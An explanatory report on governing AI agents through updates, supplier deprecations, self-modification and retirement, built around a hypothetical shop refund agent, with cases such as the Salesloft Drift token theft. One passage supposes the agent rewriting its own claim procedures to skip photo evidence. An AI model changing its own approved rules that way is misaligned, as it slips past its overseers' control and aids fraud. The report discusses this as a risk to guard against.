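The improvement is also uncertain. Only the 50 cases where the two versions got different results help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would happen about 20% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

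Some of the 20 new failures may also be due to chance, since an agent can give different answers to the same request. If the agent passes each of 100 cases nine times out of ten, about nine of them will pass in one run and fail in the next, even if the agent hasn't changed. The team therefore runs both versions ten more times on the 50 cases. A case that the old version passes every time and the new version fails every time is a real regression. If both versions occasionally fail a case, the update is probably not the cause.

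### Trials on part of the traffic

A version that passes the regression test can still mishandle requests the test didn't include. The shop therefore runs it in shadow mode first, and reviewers look mainly at the cases where the old and new versions disagree.

The shop then gives the new version 5% of live requests, chosen at random, while the old version handles the rest. Because both versions run on the same days, a delivery strike would affect both. Each customer stays with one version, so nobody can get a decision from the other version by writing again. The new version has its own credential, which allows the payment service to limit it to $4,500 in 24 hours.

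A trial of this size can't detect small differences in accuracy. In 14 days, the new version would handle 1,260 small requests. An error rate of 0.5% would produce about six errors and a rate of 1% about 13, and those counts are too close to tell apart reliably. The trial is more useful for finding problems that shadow mode can't reveal, such as customers giving up because the new version asks too many questions.

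### Approving classes of change in advance

If a supplier releases a new model every two months, deciding from scratch whether to approve each one would be slow and probably inconsistent. Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, because significant changes to an authorised device normally require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

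The plan has three parts, which the shop can adapt.

| Part | For a medical device | For new versions of the refund agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Any new version of the same model from the same supplier, with the same tools and permissions |
| Modification protocol | The methods and pass marks for developing, testing and releasing each change | The 1,000-case comparison, new attacks, three days in shadow mode and 14 days at 5% |
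| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | The expected savings, and a possible loss of $4,500 a day during the trial |

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, sets out two questions for a manufacturer to ask when a change is ready. The first is whether the plan describes the change, and the second is whether the manufacturer followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer only has to document the change. Otherwise, it has to work out whether it needs a new application, and the FDA expects that it usually will. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must carry out the change exactly as the plan prescribes.

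*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 44.6% of these cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%.

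The two versions gave the same answer for 290 patients. The published rates imply that, of the other ten, the new version was right about eight and the old version about two. The plan required the researchers to show only that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse on each measure. A margin that wide would be useless for the refund agent, which is allowed to get at most 1% of its decisions wrong. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

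Two of the FDA's other rules are useful for agents. A plan applies only to the version of the device the FDA authorised it with, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to establish the plan again. Similarly, if the shop raised its refund limit from $100 to $250, its plan for model updates would lapse, because the estimated losses were based on the lower limit.

Manufacturers also have to assess the combined effect of their planned changes. Small declines add up. If each of ten updates raised the refund agent's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would go from 0.5% to 1.5%, although no single update looked serious. The shop therefore compares each new version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version.

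Other features carry over less well. A device maker plans its own changes, whereas the shop may not know what its supplier has changed. Fibresolve gives an opinion to a doctor, while the refund agent makes payments itself. Its customers also adapt their tricks, so testing it on a fixed set of old cases isn't enough. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer. At the shop, the finance director should approve the plan, because otherwise the product team would set its own pass marks.

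The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in its initial assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be.

### Changes forced by a supplier

A supplier can also force a change by closing a service. OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building agents, stored their instructions, tool settings and conversations on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in March 2025 that it planned to close the interface, and that August it gave customers a year's notice. The interface closed on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) explained that the newer Responses API was simpler and now had the same features.

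Moving to the new interface could change an agent's behaviour even if its model and instructions stayed the same. OpenAI told developers that their own software would now manage conversation history, tool calls and retries. A mistake in the retry code could make a refund agent pay a customer twice, unless the payment service rejected the duplicate. After the old system closed, developers could transfer the conversations stored in it only if they had kept copies.

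The migration guide recommended reusable prompts stored with OpenAI as a replacement for assistants. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close that feature too, on 30 November, 96 days after closing the Assistants API. Evals, its hosted testing service, would close on the same day. A shop that kept its only copy of the regression test in Evals could have lost it during the migration. The instructions, tests and conversation records should therefore also exist outside the supplier's platform.

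Notices don't always reach the people they affect, or make sense to them. In the forum thread *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a developer wrote that clients had seen no warning in their dashboards. In *Deprecation Notice* (2025), a customer who used OpenAI through another company's software posted the warning email and asked what to do. Instead of relying on email, the shop can have a program check OpenAI's list of models every day, since the list can include shutdown dates.

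OpenAI currently promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. But in October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Three months' notice would be tight for the refund agent. If the shop treated a replacement from a new generation of models as a new launch, it would need two weeks of shadow mode, two weeks of suggestions and 39 days of limited rollout, or 67 days in total. With 92 days' notice, the shop would have only 25 days to adapt and test the agent, with little time for a second attempt. Two weeks' notice would be too short, so the shop doesn't use preview models for refunds.

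A deadline does not justify lowering the pass mark. If no replacement passes in time, clerks take over the work, and the shop may have to retire the agent. A tested fallback model from another supplier reduces this risk, but keeping its tests up to date takes staff time, and the shop may never need the model.

### Agents that change continually

The refund agent can also change itself. Its memory grows with every case, and the shop could allow it to write new procedures based on past mistakes. Suppose it writes, "Glass lamps often break in transit, so don't ask for a photograph." This would speed up honest claims, but fraudsters would soon discover that they no longer need evidence.

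ACM separates the approved configuration from what happens while the agent runs, and the running agent can't alter that configuration. The shop applies this by dividing the agent's memory in two. The agent may store facts about a case, such as a customer's promise to send a photograph. A general rule about how to treat claims counts as an instruction, even if the agent calls it a memory, so the agent can submit it only as a draft. Once a week, a person reads the drafts, and the product team tests the accepted ones together because rules that are harmless on their own may conflict.

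Some people object that separate stages of testing, launch and monitoring don't suit agents that keep changing. An agent that learns from every case may change thousands of times while reviewers check 3,000 test decisions, so the shop would be approving a version it no longer uses. Waiting a week for each improvement would also remove much of the benefit of learning, especially for an agent that has to respond to new kinds of fraud.

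The usual reply is that the shop can approve limits and tested properties instead of one fixed version. For example, the agent may change as long as it can't pay more than $100 without approval, its error rate stays below 1% and it passes the nightly tests. The FDA accepted this idea in principle. Its December 2024 guidance (reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024) covered devices that automatically update their AI models, provided the changes follow an authorised plan.

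This reply works well for limits, which the payment service enforces however much the agent has changed. It is less convincing for tested properties, because an agent could become vulnerable to a new prompt injection overnight without any change in its measured error rate. Reviewers also need time to detect a decline. The shop's weekly sample would probably reveal a rise in errors from 0.5% to 2%, but if the agent had rewritten its procedures every hour, nobody could easily tell which of that week's 168 versions had caused it.

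The agent should therefore change its own procedures no faster than the shop can measure the effects. For refunds, one release a week is enough. A fraud detector might need daily changes, which the organisation could allow if the detector only flagged payments for people to check. If the detector could also block customers' accounts, the organisation would need slower changes or a firm daily limit on how many accounts the detector could block.

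## Retiring an agent and disconnecting its systems

Some problems call for removing an agent instead of changing it again. Unlike an emergency stop, which has to be fast, a planned retirement leaves time to take the steps in a safe order.

### Grounds for retirement

Under the refund agent's purpose statement, the shop retires the agent if it keeps making too many errors, loses its owner or its model, or is no longer needed because a fixed program can do the work. An agent's purpose can also end, for example when a company closes the service the agent supported. The company may also replace an agent with a better one, or retire it because it costs more than it saves.

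The cost of reviewing an agent's work is easy to overlook because the agent itself may be cheap to run. If better packaging cut the shop's refund requests from 2,000 a day to 150, the agent would settle about 120 of those without staff. But reviewers would still examine 100 random runs, 20 suspicious ones and a few alerts every day, so the agent would save no staff time. The shop could review fewer runs, but it would then take longer to notice a rise in errors.

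Retiring an agent is probably riskiest when it is being replaced, because people are focused on the new system. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* warns that careless removal can cause security problems, outages and angry users.

### How agents outlive their purpose

An idle agent rarely causes complaints, so nobody has a pressing reason to remove it. According to *Decommissioning AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Kovrr, when a company cancels a project, the team moves on and the budget ends, so nobody runs a retirement process and the agent's credentials remain valid. Kovrr cites a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. It cautions that this is an estimate, and that companies often rename such projects or let them lapse without formally closing them.

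People also keep an agent when nobody knows what depends on it, because they are afraid that switching it off will break something. These dependencies get harder to identify every year, as the people who built the agent leave.

Prakash and colleagues propose giving every active agent an expiry date, so that it is shut down unless someone renews it. In their hospital simulation, they assume that each agent has a 5% chance per month of losing its owner. At that rate, 46% of agents would lose their owner within a year. Even a much lower rate would leave a large company with many ownerless agents.

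An expiry date can also stop a useful agent while its owner is on holiday. The shop therefore sets the refund agent's expiry one month after each scheduled review and sends warnings to the owner and the deputy. If neither responds, the agent pauses on the expiry date, and the shop waits another 30 days before starting to retire it.

### How common abandoned agents are

Most available figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell tools for managing machine identities. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), sponsored by Token Security, reports that only 21% of organisations have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and only 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. According to The Paypers, the study surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026.

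These answers don't measure how many agents remain. A small company may remove its only agent properly without a formal process. But companies can be confident that they see all their agents and still miss some. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year.

Token Security's own data provide a more direct measure. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports the company's finding that 65.4% of deployed agentic chatbots had never been used but still had active credentials, though it gives no sample size. Some of those chatbots may have been only a few days old, and the figure leaves out agents that people used and then dropped. It is therefore evidence of a lot of unused access, but not an estimate of how many agents organisations have abandoned.

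Some organisations don't have the records to find out. In another survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), which Oasis Security paid for, more than 16% did not track the creation of AI-related identities. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, 76% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported using more non-human identities, which include ordinary service accounts and keys as well as agents.

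An organisation can measure its own situation better than any of these surveys can. Prakash and colleagues suggest counting agents that run without an active owner or approval, and measuring how long credentials remain valid after an agent is retired. In their maturity model, a median of more than 30 days puts an organisation at the lowest level, while the highest level requires 48 hours or less. They set these thresholds by expert judgement. Even 48 hours is longer than necessary for a payment key, which the shop can revoke in minutes.

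### The shutdown sequence

Suppose that, two years after launch, the shop's couriers start collecting damaged goods and scanning them at the door. A fixed program can now pay the refund when the scan arrives, so the shop retires the refund agent.

By then, the agent has a key for the payment service and two delegated logins. One lets it pay refunds that a senior clerk has approved, and the other lets it read a fraud investigator's case notes. A nightly job reopens cases when customers have sent late photographs. A memory store holds notes on customers. Two other agents depend on this agent: a stock agent uses its reports of broken goods to decide what to reorder, and a chat agent checks refund statuses with it.

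| Step | What the shop does | What goes wrong in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find dependants | Gives the stock and chat agents another source of information | If the refund agent stops first, the stock agent may treat missing reports as zero breakages and reorder a faulty lamp |
| 2. Stop new work | Sends all new requests to the fixed program | If clerks take over the open cases first, new ones keep arriving and the list is soon out of date |
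| 3. Finish or hand over open tasks | Lets the agent finish for a week, then gives the rest to clerks | If the payment key goes first, customers may receive an approval but no money |
| 4. End sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Ends the photograph sub-agent, the nightly job and automatic restarts | If the credentials go first, the job fails every night, and an engineer may "repair" it with a new key |
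| 5. Revoke credentials | Cancels the payment key and both logins, and blocks the agent's identity at every connected system | If the agent's server goes first, the shop may lose its list of credentials, which still work elsewhere |
| 6. Export or delete memory | Copies the notes it needs for disputes, then deletes the store | If the memory goes before the open cases close, the agent asks customers for the same photographs again |
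| 7. Preserve evidence | Moves logs, versions and test results to a separate archive | If the platform account closes first, the supplier may delete the logs with it |
| 8. Release resources | Closes the server, storage and platform account | If this waits until the end of the watch, the shop pays for idle machines for months |
| 9. Test that access fails | Tries every old credential | If the register entry closes first, nobody may be responsible for a key that still works |
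| 10. Watch for further calls | Sends an alert if anything uses the agent's identity | If the watch ends after a week, it can miss a monthly job |
| 11. Close the register entry | Records what happened, who confirmed it and which data the shop still holds | If the entry closes early, the remaining deletion dates have no owner |

This order suits a planned retirement. If someone may have stolen the payment key, the shop should revoke it immediately, even though clerks will then have to sort out the unfinished cases.

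#### Finding what depends on the agent

The register lists only the dependants that someone recorded. To find the others, the product team searches the logs for every system that called the agent or read its output in the past 13 months, which is long enough to include annual tasks. The team then pauses the agent for two hours on an ordinary weekday to see what fails, a method engineers call a scream test.

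Pausing the agent would quickly reveal that the chat agent depends on it, because customers ask about refunds all day. It would not reveal that the stock agent does too, because that agent reads only a weekly report. The logs would show the stock agent reading the report, but not a manager copying its figures into a spreadsheet, so the team also announces the retirement to staff a month ahead.

#### Finishing the open cases

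Most requests take the refund agent two minutes, but some stay open while the agent waits for a customer. If 100 customers a day take an average of three days to send a missing photograph, about 300 cases are open at any time. Handing them all to clerks would take 25 hours and cost $1,000.

If the agent can work on existing cases for another week, perhaps 30 will remain, which clerks can settle in two and a half hours. This saves about $900, but the agent keeps its access for that week. The trade is reasonable if the agent is working well and the shop lowers the agent's payment cap from $75,000 to $4,500 for the week. An agent being retired for repeated errors should hand over everything immediately.

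The old agent and the new program must not both handle the same claim, so the shop assigns each request according to when it first arrived. A customer who writes again about an old case still reaches the old agent. As a second safeguard, the payment service limits total refunds per order.

#### Revoking access at every connected system

A delegated login usually includes a refresh token, which lets the software get new access tokens without asking the person again. If the shop cancels only the access token, the agent can get another.

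NHI Mgmt Group, a journal on machine identities, suggests ending active sessions and short-lived tokens first, then removing permanent secrets and disabling the identity. This order interrupts current activity fastest, but anyone who still has a permanent key may be able to start a new session before that key is removed. Because the refund agent has already stopped working, the shop cancels the payment key and refresh tokens first, then any access tokens that remain.

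An agent with a delegated login may still be using the senior clerk's authority a year after that clerk resigned. Bengio and colleagues say organisations need clear policies on whether credentials expire, transfer or require new authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. Expiry is the safest default for payments, because a new clerk should decide whether to delegate any authority to the agent.

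The shop has to revoke the agent's access at the payment service and the other connected systems, even if the supplier has closed the product. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. The company offered agents that could act in users' other applications, and it shut down the product's hosting and related resources after an intrusion in March 2026. In April it learned that the attacker had probably taken users' access tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company.

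Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. After a supplier closes its servers, a copied token can remain valid at Google until somebody revokes it there. Vercel (2026) similarly advises its own customers to replace exposed passwords and keys before deleting a project or account, because deletion alone leaves those secrets working in other systems.

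#### Testing the shutdown

Before revoking anything, the security team sends a harmless request with each credential, such as a search for a test order, and confirms that it succeeds. The team does this because a failed request doesn't prove that a credential no longer works. The payment service might be offline, or the test might contain a mistake.

After the revocation, the team sends the same requests from a computer outside the agent's old network. Each request should return a message that the credential is invalid; a timeout doesn't count. For the delegated logins, the team also checks that the refresh tokens can't produce new access tokens. It then destroys its test copies.

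The shop watches for further calls for 100 days, which covers monthly and quarterly jobs. Any call in that time would fail, but it would show that a forgotten program or a thief still had a credential. An annual job might not run until later, so the payment service rejects the old identity permanently. The shop also never gives that identity to another agent, because the new agent might inherit permissions that somebody had overlooked.

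### Deleting personal data and keeping evidence

The refund agent's memory may contain a note that a customer has claimed three broken lamps. Once the shop retires the agent, it no longer needs that note to handle refunds, and the GDPR bars the shop from keeping personal data longer than its purposes require. But if the note led to a refused refund, deleting it could remove the only explanation for the decision.

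The GDPR gives people a right to have data erased, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records and the defence of legal claims. These exceptions cover particular records, so they don't justify keeping the whole memory store in case it proves useful. Before deleting the store, the shop copies the notes that influenced open disputes into the case files. An administrator exports them with a staff login, so the agent's own credential doesn't need to stay active.

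EU law sets few fixed periods for a refund agent, so the shop has to choose and justify most of its own.

| Record | How long the shop keeps it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes on customers | Up to 30 days after the last case closes | The agent no longer needs them |
| Messages and photographs | Six months after the decision, or until a dispute ends | Most complaints arrive soon after a refusal |
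| Decisions, with reasons | Three years | EU sellers are liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery, and a dispute takes time |
| Payment records | Up to ten years | Tax and accounting law |
| Tool calls, without message text | One year | Security problems may come to light late |
| Instructions, versions and test results | As long as the decisions | They help explain the decisions and seldom contain personal data |

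The longest retention period depends on the country and the type of sale. For example, a retailer that uses the EU's One-Stop Shop to declare VAT on sales to other member states has to keep records of those sales, including later price reductions, for ten years. This rule requires the retailer to keep the amount of a refund, but not a photograph of the customer's living room.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk agent's logs also applies to the last entries, so these must be kept after the agent is retired. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, as the website Roval AI notes, regardless of when it is retired. For example, an employer that built its own recruitment agent, put it into service in January 2028 and retired it in January 2031 would have to keep the documentation until January 2038.

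The shop also has to delete copies of the data. The memory store may have a search index made of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each note's meaning, and these can remain after the notes are deleted. Backups may last another month. The supplier may also hold copies, and the GDPR requires a processor's contract to provide for deleting or returning personal data when the service ends. The shop asks the supplier for written confirmation and records the date when the last backup expires.

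Replacing customers' names with case numbers makes the archive safer, but the data usually still count as personal if the shop can match the numbers to the names. The archive therefore needs its own access limits and a deletion date, or the shop will be left with a permanent store of everything the agent read.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Salesloft held the tokens for many companies' connections in one place.

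The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a platform for storing code, between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to Salesloft, as reported in SecurityWeek. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, so these Google investigators concluded that they mainly wanted credentials. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

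Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also took valid tokens for services besides Salesforce that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Most of the case concerns access that was still in use, but at least one victim was no longer a customer. SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* (2025) describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. A token still connected Drift to SpyCloud's Salesforce system, and the theft exposed data about its customers. SpyCloud disconnected that token and deactivated all its remaining Drift and Salesloft integrations only after the incident. If it had revoked the token when it stopped using the product, the attackers could not have used that route.

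Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Three days earlier, attackers had taken just over three minutes to copy the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. On 28 August, Google widened its advice and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

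Besides revoking one token, Cloudflare disabled the Drift account, removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions, and disconnected every outside service from Salesforce. It then reconnected those services one by one, with new secrets and stricter controls. It also searched the stolen text for credentials that customers might have pasted into support messages, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving those tokens. It now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week.

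Replacing secrets often limits how long a stolen one works, but a weekly schedule would not have prevented a three-minute theft. Removing unused access in advance or keeping secrets out of support messages would have prevented it. The refund agent would be easier to disconnect because the shop has a short list of its credentials and shares none of them with other agents. But if its platform supplier stored them alongside other customers' tokens, one break-in could expose them all. When the shop leaves that supplier, it should cancel the tokens at the systems that accept them rather than rely on the supplier's promise that it deleted its copies.

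### Retiring an agent and retiring its model

When the shop retires the refund agent, other agents and customers continue to use its model. If the supplier withdraws the model, the agent is still not retired, because its payment key still works and its nightly job still starts. The job may fail every night, or the agent's software may switch to a fallback model and continue paying refunds. The shop therefore needs the same shutdown sequence whether or not the model still exists.

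In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also plans to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and uncertainty about whether models have morally relevant interests. Stored weights can't act by themselves, so keeping them is less risky than leaving a forgotten payment key active, which anyone who finds it could use.

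Anthropic's commitment does not give customers continued access to old models. The shop can't count on rerunning a retired agent to investigate a decision from two years earlier, so it has to rely on the records it kept.

### What the guidance leaves out

Australia's requirements are the most direct. The Digital Transformation Agency already required government departments to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to an AI system. Its addendum on agents says departments should also shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. These additions cover sub-agents reasonably well if a department treats each one as an agent. They don't mention credentials or anything that depends on the agent, and a department that read "remove" literally could delete logs it needed as evidence.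 Retention duties set out elsewhere still apply, so departments have to archive the logs before removing them from the agent's systems.

Under NIST's risk management framework, organisations should have procedures to phase out AI systems safely and without increasing risks. The framework's generative AI profile lists considerations including data retention, leaks after decommissioning, dependencies between systems, and users' emotional attachment. This list is broader than the Australian one and more helpful for finding what depends on an agent. But Prakash and colleagues point out that organisations still have to design the process for removing access themselves.

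The Singapore Consensus companion report, by Bengio and colleagues, leaves retirement out of its lifecycle stages and lists it as a subject for future work, including how to delete or export data, revoke credentials, end sub-agents and background tasks, release cloud and network resources, and preserve audit evidence. The list covers most of the shop's sequence but omits finding dependants beforehand and testing access afterwards. Without those two steps, a shutdown that follows all the others can still break another agent or leave a key active.

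Prakash and colleagues go furthest in linking these steps, since their model automatically revokes an agent's credentials at retirement and keeps its decision logs. In their simulated 400-bed hospital, revocation took 3.1 days under the full model and 15.5 days under the simplified NIST framework. This difference again reflects their assumptions, because they built automated retirement into only the full model. A hospital could test whether automation speeds up revocation by recording when each agent retires and when its last credential stops working, before and after automating the process.
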